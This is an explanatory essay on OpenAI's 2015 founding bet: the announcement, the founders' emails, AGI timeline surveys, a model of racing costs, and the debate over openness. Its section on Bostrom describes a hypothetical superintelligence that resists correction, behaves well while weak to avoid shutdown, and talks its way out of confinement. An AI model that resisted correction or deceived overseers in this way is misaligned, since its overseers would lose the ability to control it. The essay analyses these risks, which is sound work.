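# Whether artificial general intelligence can be built and kept a net benefit to humanity: the founding bet of OpenAI

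## What OpenAI bet on, and where AI stood in 2015

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. A group of researchers and technology investors founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Their long-term aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people across the whole range of intellectual work. They believed that AGI could do humanity great good or great harm, and that a laboratory with the right motives could make the good outcome more likely.

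### The announcement

Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a deep learning researcher from Google, announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). They described a nonprofit that would advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", with no need to earn a financial return. Sam Altman, of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. Donors had committed $1 billion, but the laboratory expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

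Brockman and Sutskever wrote that existing AI systems were impressive but narrow. They expected researchers to keep removing the limits, and "in the extreme case" the systems would "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task". They found it hard to fathom how much good human-level AI could do, or how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". They gave no date. Because nobody could tell when human-level AI might come within reach, they wanted a leading laboratory that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

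Copies of the announcement differ by one important word, "safely". On OpenAI's own page, as it stood in June 2026, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and that version ends "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* quoted the same ending from OpenAI's website that week. Very probably, then, the original included "safely" and someone at OpenAI later removed it, though it is unclear when. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) has the shorter ending on the day of the launch, but it combines separate sentences into one quotation, so it is poor evidence for a second early version.

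The missing word matters because it limited openness by putting safety first where wide distribution was dangerous. In a mission statement published the following June, OpenAI (2016) said it would build "safe AI" and spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible, but placed no condition on distribution. OpenAI's official filings word the mission differently, and Fortune (2026) traced the revisions to that wording year by year.

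### Five claims in one

The founders' bet contains five claims:

1. AGI is possible: a machine can do what human intelligence does.
2. Researchers can reach it within decades. The founders named no date, but hiring engineers for the purpose makes little sense if the goal is centuries away. In 2019 Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, explained why they took AGI seriously, and one of them wrote that it might arrive on a timescale relevant to his own lifetime.
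3. Its makers can align its behaviour, so that even a very capable system does what they intend.
4. Humanity at large can share in the gains, and they do not stay with whoever owns the system.
5. OpenAI's taking part improves the odds, compared with a world in which the founders had stayed out.

Any one of these claims could be false even if the others were true. AGI might be possible but two centuries off, and the donors would have funded little beyond some useful research. Engineers might build an obedient AGI whose owners keep the proceeds. Even if the first four claims were all true, OpenAI might still do harm, for example by setting off a race in which every competitor cuts its safety work.

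Suppose someone gives each of the five claims an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. The 80 percent figure is invented, but the example shows how a person can find every claim plausible and still doubt that all five are true.

The claim about OpenAI's own part is that a good outcome was more likely with OpenAI than without it. A founder therefore had grounds to join if he thought his joining would raise the probability of a good outcome from 25 to 30 percent, but should have stayed away if he thought it would lower it from 75 to 70. The founders' emails of 2015 contain reasoning of this kind.

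### What the terms mean

AGI has no settled definition, even within OpenAI. The company's 2015 announcement does not use the term, referring instead to human-level AI, which matches humans at "virtually every intellectual task". OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as systems "generally smarter than humans".

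A program that matched a competent professional at every task a person can do at a desk, such as drafting a contract, writing code or checking a proof, but did none of them better, would be at human level under the 2015 wording. It would not meet the Charter's definition, because it would match people, not outperform them, and could not do paid physical work such as lifting a patient or mending a roof. Conversely, a machine that outperformed people at 60 percent of paid work but could not do the rest would meet the Charter's definition and fail the 2015 one.

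Survey researchers use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their results vary sharply with the wording of the question. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Most of the 352 respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their pooled forecast gave a 50 percent chance within 45 years. A smaller group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their pooled forecast gave a 50 percent chance within 122 years. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. The 77-year gap suggests that the respondents had no clear picture of what they were forecasting.

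Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A system could be an AGI by any of the definitions above and fall well short of that.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. A system can be misaligned without being malicious. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the physicist Max Tegmark described an engineer who is about to flood a valley for a hydroelectric plant and finds an anthill there. The engineer has nothing against ants but floods the valley anyway, because the project's goals and the ants' goals do not match.

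Net benefit means that humanity's total gains exceed its total harms, taking into account possible catastrophes and who receives the gains. A rise in average income is not enough to establish this. If the same technology carried a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, or if all the new income went to a few thousand people, most ways of weighing the gains against the harms would not show a net benefit.

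### Sixty years of AI before OpenAI

The founders of AI sought general intelligence from the beginning. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Several pioneers expected results soon. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went back to the original sources of their forecasts. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

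Muehlhauser also found that some of the most famous examples of this optimism are unreliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that Minsky had predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said so. Not everyone was so hopeful, either. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 percent thought adult human-level intelligence was more than 50 years away.

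The forecasts with dates still failed. Programs that worked on simplified problems did not work on real ones, and around 1973 the American and British governments cut their support. Researchers moved to narrower work, and in the 1980s they sold "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from specialists. One of these saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring computer orders. In Muehlhauser's reading, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. OpenAI's founders acknowledged in their announcement that people had hoped solving chess would uncover the secret of intelligence, but the solution turned out to be a search through a huge number of moves.

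OpenAI's founders bet on deep learning. In this technique, a programmer sets up a large network of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure runs examples through the network and gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. The programmer doesn't write rules about cats or verbs, and the same method works for images, speech and translation.

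The clearest evidence came from an annual image-recognition contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each program had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories and could offer five guesses per picture, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A program's "top-5 error" was the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong. The figures for 2014 and 2015 come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

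| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed image features) | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed image features) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision, later known as AlexNet (deep network) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (deep networks) | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (deep network) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (deep network) | 3.57% |

Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton made up the SuperVision team. They trained a network with 60 million parameters on graphics processors. The runner-up in 2012 used older methods and had an error of 26.2 percent. A year later, the great majority of entrants used deep networks.

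*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) reported an error of 4.94 percent, below the 5.1 percent of a trained human annotator. The paper cautioned that this did not mean machines saw better than humans in general. The human figure came from 1,500 pictures, and many of the human errors arose because the annotator could not tell apart some of the 120 breeds of dog or did not know that a category existed. The contest was good evidence that one method could improve very fast on a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence about general intelligence.

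In January 2014 Google confirmed that it had bought DeepMind, a British start-up that also aimed to build general-purpose AI, for a reported $400 million to $500 million, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* added that Google was setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal.

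### Bostrom and the control problem

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI about as able as its designers could help design a better one, which could design a better one still, so AI might move quickly from human level to far beyond it. He also held that intelligence and goals vary independently, so a very capable system might pursue almost any goal, including a pointless one. Staying switched on, keeping its goal unchanged and acquiring resources would help a system achieve nearly any goal, so a system with a badly chosen goal would have a reason to resist correction. While it was still weak, it would also have a reason to behave well, because its overseers would otherwise shut it down. Good results in early tests would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave once it was strong.

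Bostrom used the term "control problem" for the task of making sure that a superintelligence does what its builders want, given that they may get only one attempt. One approach is to restrict what the system can do, for example by sealing it off from the outside world or fitting tripwires that shut it down. Bostrom thought this would work temporarily at best, because a system much cleverer than its guards might talk its way out. The other approach is to shape what the system wants, either by writing its goals down directly or by having it work out what people would want on careful reflection. He distinguished the control problem from the older problem of making sure that human developers serve their sponsors. A project could solve the control problem and still hand an obedient superintelligence to people who meant to use it for themselves.

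Many machine learning researchers thought the worry was premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" he wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. He also gave a technical reason in the interview on which Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* is based. Translation programs, he said, had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it, which suggests that people learn in some other way.

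The comparison with Mars works only if the danger is hundreds of years away, as Ng supposed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey on the timing of HLMI, sent to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and answered by 170. It defined HLMI more loosely than Grace and colleagues later did, as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. These results lean towards the enthusiasts, since 72 of the 170 answers came from people who had attended conferences on AGI. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors, the median date for a 50 percent chance was 2050, still within the working lives of students then entering the field.

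The respondents also estimated the probabilities of HLMI's possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 52 percent to good or extremely good outcomes and 31 percent to bad or extremely bad ones, including 18 percent for an existential catastrophe. The most-cited authors put the chance of catastrophe at 8 percent. Both groups thought a good outcome more likely, but this is not a forecast of net benefit, because someone who thinks human extinction would outweigh any possible gain will find even 8 percent far too high.

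### Why the aim was unusual

Leading researchers thought human-level AI about as likely as not by 2050, yet Müller and Bostrom described general AI as "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most of the field, with only a small minority pursuing it directly. One reason so few pursued it was that researchers had promised general intelligence before and lost money and credibility, and younger researchers learned from older ones not to overclaim. Another was that nobody could write down a plan. Researchers could measure an improvement in image recognition within weeks and publish it, but general intelligence had no agreed test. Experts also disagreed on the ingredients. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most, 48 percent of respondents chose cognitive science, 40 percent neural networks, 37 percent faster hardware and 36 percent large datasets.

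At the field's main conference, held in Montreal in the week of OpenAI's launch, MIT Technology Review's reporter found a symposium on AI's long-term consequences, but most of the technical programme consisted of new mathematical methods for existing kinds of system. The reporter thought that even a toddler's intelligence would require much more than deep learning. Altman has since recalled that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI effort. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was", he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025). He has an interest in remembering himself as a lone pioneer, but the surveys and the conference report also suggest that AGI was outside the mainstream.

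The founders were careful in their wording at first, writing of "digital intelligence" and "human-level AI" in the announcement. By the time OpenAI had 60 full-time staff, it stated outright on its mission page that it aimed to find and follow "the path to safe artificial general intelligence".

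## 2015: the founders' arguments for building AGI themselves

Early in 2015, months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman published two posts about AI on his blog. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as the release of an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

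Altman's reasoning was close to that of Bostrom, whose book he recommended. He thought a machine could destroy people without ill will, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Developers usually have a program maximise some score, and Altman had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often do so in ways nobody predicted.

He found it hard to say whether superhuman AI was ten years away or a hundred, because software that improves itself might make progress look slow and then very fast. He conceded that in 40 years researchers had made little progress on the parts that seemed really hard, such as learning and creativity. But nobody understood how human intelligence works, so the field could be "completely off track" or "one algorithm away".

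In the second post, Altman asked the United States and every other government to regulate AI development. Regulators would look for groups training very capable systems, and companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers would have to work on computers cut off from any network, and a person would have to approve each round of self-improvement. The first superhuman system would have a rule against harming humanity, and it would detect rival systems but do nothing about them. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build such rules into a machine, and he doubted that the other safeguards would catch anything except accidents. He wrote that a very good outcome was possible but "not the default case".

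### From regulation to a "Manhattan Project"

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google" to get there first. He asked whether Y Combinator, which he ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the staff earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from court records.

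This proposal follows fairly directly from Altman's posts. In the second post, he had written that what happened with the first superhuman system would be very important, and that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He also expected the builders to be a group of very clever people with a lot of resources, probably with American companies involved. If a small, rich group will build the first system, and that system matters most, then someone who can raise money and recruit engineers can affect the result by choosing who is in the group.

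In the May email, Altman promised that the project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. But on 24 June he advised Musk to hold back an open letter on regulation until the project was under way, when it could be released as the thoughts of someone now building AI.

The emails are public because Musk, who left OpenAI in 2018, later sued the company and its leaders for abandoning the nonprofit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), the jury found that he had sued too late. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages, which both sides released during the dispute. There are certainly others that neither side had a reason to release, but the founders wrote these before they had anything to defend in court.

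Taken together with the announcement, the emails contain this argument:

1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AGI (Altman).
2. Google is likely to get there first, and it would be better if someone else did (Altman and Musk).
3. AI in many people's hands is safer than AI in the hands of one company (Altman, Musk and Brockman).
4. A nonprofit can put humanity's interests first because it owes investors nothing (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Musk with doubts).
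5. A small number of researchers will decide which laboratory succeeds, and a good cause with decent pay will attract them (all four).
6. Influence over safety and policy requires a laboratory among the leaders (Brockman and Sutskever in the announcement, and Altman by implication).
7. Therefore the founders should build AGI themselves, in a well-funded nonprofit, and spread the benefits.

No founder set the argument out in this form, and the evidence for some premises was much better than for others.

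### Whether anyone could stop it

Altman gave Musk no reasons for thinking that AI was unstoppable. A plausible one is that the rewards are so large that any company or country that held back would leave them to a rival. But his own posts contain a fair case for the opposite view. He had argued that regulation would reach developers through their funding, since most investors and large technology companies don't want to break major laws, and that American companies were so far ahead that a little regulation would not give another country the lead. If only a few rich and mostly American groups could build superhuman AI, governments would have had unusually few developers to regulate.

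The two positions are compatible if AI can be slowed but not stopped for ever. The May email did not distinguish between slowing AI and stopping it. Even if AGI is certain to arrive one day, its arrival in 2060 rather than 2035 would leave 25 more years for work on control. A new laboratory that brings the date forward reduces the time for that work, which matters even if AGI "would have happened anyway".

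### Google as the rival

Musk was intensely afraid of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 he told the other founders that the chance of DeepMind creating what he called "a deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. A few days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Fortune (2023), the fight to hire Sutskever away from Google helped end Musk's friendship with Google co-founder Larry Page. In February 2023 Musk still described OpenAI's purpose this way, tweeting that it was created "to serve as a counterweight to Google" (Fortune, 2023).

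In 2017, during a quarrel with Musk over who would control OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They also objected that Musk's own terms would let him become a dictator if he chose.

None of the four offered much evidence about what Hassabis would do with AGI. Some evidence suggests that he took the danger seriously before Musk did. According to *The control key* (2023), Hassabis visited Musk's rocket factory after they met in 2012. When Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation, Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. So the case against DeepMind had to rest on its owner or on Hassabis's character, and the founders asserted more than they argued on both points. "Someone other than Google"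 also doesn't specify who should build AGI instead, and even if Google might be a poor choice, a new laboratory in a hurry might be a worse one.

### The gain from joining, and its price

A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on numbers that nobody had. It is an illustration, and the founders made no such estimate in the published emails. Let:

- g0 be the chance of a good outcome if others build AGI first,
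- g1 be the chance of a good outcome if OpenAI builds it first,
- w be the chance that OpenAI is first, if it joins,
- d be the fall in the chance of a good outcome because one more competitor makes everyone hurry.

If OpenAI stays out, the chance of a good outcome is g0. If it joins, the chance is w × g1 + (1 − w) × g0 − d. Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of joining:

w × (g1 − g0) − d

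Joining the race therefore helps only if w × (g1 − g0) is larger than d. Suppose that g0 is 0.5, g1 is 0.7 and w is 0.2. A win by OpenAI is then 20 percentage points more likely to turn out well than a win by a rival, but OpenAI wins only one time in five, so the gain is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If the extra racing lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than 4 percentage points, founding OpenAI makes the world worse, even if OpenAI is sincere and competent.

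The next table keeps the racing cost at 3 points and changes the other numbers.

| Chance that OpenAI is first (w) | OpenAI's advantage as winner (g1 − g0) | Gain before racing | Net effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | +10 points | +7 points |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | +4 points | +1 point |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | +2 points | −1 point |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | +2 points | −1 point |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −3 points |

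Musk's later estimates would put w at the bottom of any such table. In December 2018 he wrote to Altman that OpenAI had a 0 percent probability of being relevant, according to Tech Emails' index of court exhibits. If w is 0, there is no gain to offset the harm from racing.

The formula leaves out the good a laboratory can do without winning, by publishing safety research that its rivals use or by persuading governments to act. If we call that benefit s, joining helps if w × (g1 − g0) + s is larger than d. Brockman hoped for something like this in November 2015, when he told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as "a neutral group" and make the conversation about humanity winning, whichever company or group got there.

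However, w and d tend to rise together. A laboratory raises its chance of being first mainly by moving faster, and its rivals respond. In February 2016 Musk urged the others to give the company "a high sense of urgency", and he thought it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is sound advice for a company trying to win, but it has a drawback for one whose purpose is to make AI safe, because if every laboratory overestimates its rivals, all of them will hurry more than they need to.

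Founders can most easily deceive themselves about g1 − g0, because each is likely to think himself a more trustworthy winner than his competitors. Suppose that five laboratories each see a gain of 4 points from joining and a loss of 3 from racing, so all five join. If they are in fact equally trustworthy, there were no gains, and the world has lost 15 points if the losses from racing simply add up. Musk later reasoned in a similar way. In 2023, eight years after he and Altman founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, he started xAI as a counterweight to OpenAI. He said that AGI looked certain to happen and that he could "either be a spectator or a participant", as Fortune (2023) reported. He added that nobody should want one company to dominate AI.

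### Safety in many hands

In his June email, Altman wrote that the project's mission was to build "the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and said it "seems the safest". Brockman explained how this would make AI safer in a message to Musk in March 2016, while drafting answers for a Wired fact-checker. He wrote that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check. He added that OpenAI didn't claim to have all the answers and might not always share a dangerous technology immediately.

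Musk gave the fullest version of the argument in September 2016, when Altman interviewed him for Y Combinator in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016). He thought it very dangerous for one company or a small group of people to control advanced AI. Even if they meant well, a dictator or a foreign intelligence service might steal it. He worried mainly that a person would use AI badly, and did not expect AI to turn on people of its own accord "right off the bat". He proposed making the technology widely available as the best alternative he could think of.

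The argument depends on three conditions. The systems have to be roughly equal, as Brockman said, or the strongest one faces no check. Defence has to be about as easy as attack, since a thousand well-meaning owners of a program that designs viruses may be unable to undo the harm if one murderous owner releases a virus. And the systems have to obey their owners.

Altman's blog posts cast doubt on two of these. He had warned there that self-improving software could make progress go "vertical", in which case whoever is slightly ahead may soon be far ahead. He had also warned that a superhuman system might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. Giving more people such a system doesn't remove that danger, and it creates more opportunities for an accident. For example, if each holder of a powerful system independently had a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic accident, the chance of at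 least one accident among a hundred holders would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100).

Musk's answer to the problem of obedience was for people to merge with AI by connecting their brains to computers at high speed. Nobody would then need to fear an AI dictator "because we are the AI, collectively". He thought this would solve the control problem, provided everyone who wanted the connection could have it. No such device existed in 2016, so he was hoping for a second technology that would have to arrive before AGI or alongside it. His point about theft is also weaker than it seems. A dictator might have to steal an AI if one company held the only copy, but could get it without stealing if it were available to everyone.

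The founders hesitated over how widely to share AI. In their drafts of the launch statement, written on 8 December, Musk and Altman wrote of spreading AI "as broadly as possible" and made no exception for safety. Someone evidently added "safely" before the launch three days later, since the word appears in a copy of OpenAI's statement that the blogger Patrick Durusau made that night. Critics attacked the policy of openness within a week, and by January Sutskever was telling the other founders that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to AGI.

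Altman has since moved away from the worry behind the argument. In an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, which The Singju Post transcribed, he said he used to worry a lot about AI concentrating power in a few people or companies, but now expected everyone who took it up to become much more powerful.

### A nonprofit that could hire the best

The founders expected a nonprofit to behave better because it would have no shareholders. In the announcement, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that freedom from financial obligations would let researchers concentrate on doing good. In his June email, Altman applied the same idea to researchers' pay. They would receive a competitive salary and a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups, so they could become rich without their wealth depending on the value of their own inventions. Researchers paid this way would have no financial reason to release a product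 early.

On 20 November, Musk objected that combining start-up shares with a nonprofit salary made the incentives less clear. He suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company beside a charity. He lost the argument at the time, but in July 2017 Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on and might no longer be. OpenAI (2024) published both messages to show that Musk had never been firmly committed to the nonprofit structure.

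People without a profit motive still have other reasons to hurry. Scientists want to be first, and founders who think a rival's victory would be a disaster want to be first even more. Musk told Altman in the 2016 interview that many nonprofits lack urgency but that OpenAI had it because its people believed in the mission. He meant this as praise, but it is also a reason to doubt that a nonprofit would be slower or more careful than a company.

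The argument about talent had better evidence, because the founders tested it straight away. Altman heard on the morning of the launch that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to every founding salary and asked each recruit for a personal promise to ignore other offers. Brockman set out the competing figures for Musk in February 2016, in a message that *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces:

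| Employer | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, founding team | $275,000, plus a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups |
| OpenAI, new staff | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 |
| DeepMind, offer to one founding member | $250,000 in all |
| Google, current pay of one candidate | $165,000, plus $600,000 in shares |
| Facebook, current pay of one candidate | $800,000, much of it in shares |
| Facebook, spoken offer to one founding member | about $1.25 million |

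Brockman heard most of these figures secondhand, and candidates have a motive to quote high ones. Still, OpenAI's pay was close to DeepMind's and far below what Google and Facebook were giving their most valued people. In his draft of the launch statement, Musk had warned that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". In the published version, this became "the work is difficult". The founding team joined anyway, which is good evidence that the mission attracted people. It is weaker evidence that safety in particular attracted them, since researchers may also have come to work with Sutskever or for the freedom to publish.

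Talent alone might not be enough to build AGI. Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, that "powerful ideas are produced by top people", and that large clusters of computers mattered less. By July 2017 he was telling Musk that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI if the computers were too slow. If the main shortage is money for computers, offering researchers a mission and a good salary does not solve it.

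### Whether safety needed a frontier laboratory

In the announcement, Brockman and Sutskever had called for "a leading research institution". The word "leading" matters because a charity that studies the risks can publish its concerns, but it has no say over what a company builds and may never see the systems that worry it. Altman's plan for the letter on regulation suggests that he also believed people would listen more to someone who was building AI.

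A donor who wanted safer AI could instead have multiplied the size of the safety research field, without adding a competitor to the race to build AGI. Musk had already begun funding research on AI risk in January 2015 through the Future of Life Institute. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, put his gift at $10 million in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), for the institute to pass on to other researchers. GiveWell also noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year. At that rate, the $100 million that Altman and Brockman first planned to raise could have run both institutes for 50 years.

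Altman gave this alternative some support in his second blog post, where he wrote that the research needed for safeguards was "almost entirely separate" from the work then under way to make AI more capable. If so, a safety laboratory had little to learn from building powerful systems. The opposite view is that nobody can make a system safe before knowing what kind of system it will be, so useful safety work has to follow close behind the newest models. The question was hard to settle in 2015 because the systems of the day, which sorted photographs and played video games, had hardly any of the properties that worried Bostrom.

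### Early safeguards

On 24 June, Altman proposed putting five people in charge: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all". This was a very small committee for a project intended to keep AI out of a few people's hands, and the email includes no way for anyone else to overrule or replace its members.

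By November Altman was instead proposing a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. Sutskever was about to become research director, though in June Altman had thought that whoever ran the research team should probably stay off the governing board, so that the people doing the work would not also judge it.

The same November email contains the strictest safeguard proposed that year. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Musk replied about the corporate structure but did not address the rule. The published emails do not show whether the board ever adopted it, and the announcement three weeks later did not mention it.

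Even if the board did adopt it, the rule covered only release, so OpenAI could have trained a system of any power without asking the board. Bostrom had argued that the danger begins before release, because a sufficiently capable system might persuade people to let it out of confinement. The rule also relied on someone recognising the danger and bringing it to the board, and three of the board's five members would be the people most committed to the project.

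### A billion dollars, mostly unpaid

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told Brockman on 22 November that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." Brockman and Sutskever used that figure in the announcement. Fortune (2015) reported the same day on "the $1 billion donated", although the money had only been promised.

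The gifts were much smaller. By February 2016 Altman was asking Musk for $20 million a year for three years. OpenAI (2024) put the nonprofit's total receipts at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. OpenAI published those figures while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, but the Los Angeles Times gives an even lower figure for Musk, $38 million. OpenAI's figures also fit the tax filings, which according to TechStory show $133.2 million in donations up to 2021, about 13 percent of the billion, and nothing from YC Research, one of the named funders.

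The announcement set no timetable and said OpenAI would spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in the first few years, so the founders may not have thought of it as due soon. Musk's private promise to cover the rest is harder to explain away. Others gave about $90 million, so he would have had to give some $900 million, but he stopped contributing after the quarrel over control.

The shortfall weakened the claim that a nonprofit would be free of commercial pressure, because that freedom depended on donors covering the research's costs. In September 2016, nine months after the launch, Altman sent Musk terms that Microsoft had proposed. OpenAI would get $60 million of computing for $10 million, a discount larger than Musk's total donations, and would advise Microsoft on what to offer in its cloud.

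## 2015–2018: objections to openness and racing, and the OpenAI Charter

When OpenAI launched, Altman and Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that it would give its work away. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence one day, but said they would be open source and usable by anyone, not "just Google". Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that this policy could end in human extinction.

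### Alexander's case against open AI

Alexander imagined a group of rich people in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They design a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, and they post the instructions to every household. If someone builds the bomb badly, it blows up half the world. The plan prevents a monopoly, but everyone dies within a week.

His argument about AI rests on two assumptions. The first is that AI may improve very suddenly, in what he called a "hard takeoff", so that a program about as clever as a cow in January is far beyond any human in February. The second is that a safe AI takes longer to build than an unsafe one, because its builders have to test it and learn to control it.

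Suppose two people are racing to build the first superhuman AI. "Dr. Good" knows that AI could get out of control and will test his system for as long as necessary. "Dr. Amoral" only wants to finish first, so he skips the testing and would win a fair race. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair, with all the best researchers on Dr. Good's team. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he discovers, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on a superintelligence while Dr. Good is still testing.

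Levy had asked the founders whether a villain could use their technology. Altman answered that many AIs in the hands of mostly good people would restrain the occasional bad actor. Alexander replied that this assumes people can control a superintelligence. He added that spreading AI widely would help little if AI advanced suddenly, because there would be little time between the first useful AI and the point where nobody controlled any of them.

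Alexander accepted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, since the main danger is then an owner with too much power. He thought even that danger was small next to extinction. He would not have chosen Google's Larry Page to rule the world, but he preferred that to everyone dying. He also argued that competitors had worn down Microsoft's dominance and that governments tend to act against companies that grow too strong.

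His evidence for a sudden jump was weaker than the rest. He pointed out that evolution took some 20 million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but people took only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. However, people made most of that second advance by accumulating knowledge over many generations, with much the same brains. The example shows how much a given level of intelligence can achieve over time, not that intelligence itself can shoot up in a month.

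### "Open" as sharing the benefits

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within the hour (*OpenAI Email Archives*).

Sutskever agreed that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous who has an "overwhelming amount of hardware". But he said OpenAI would not publish everything for ever. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup."

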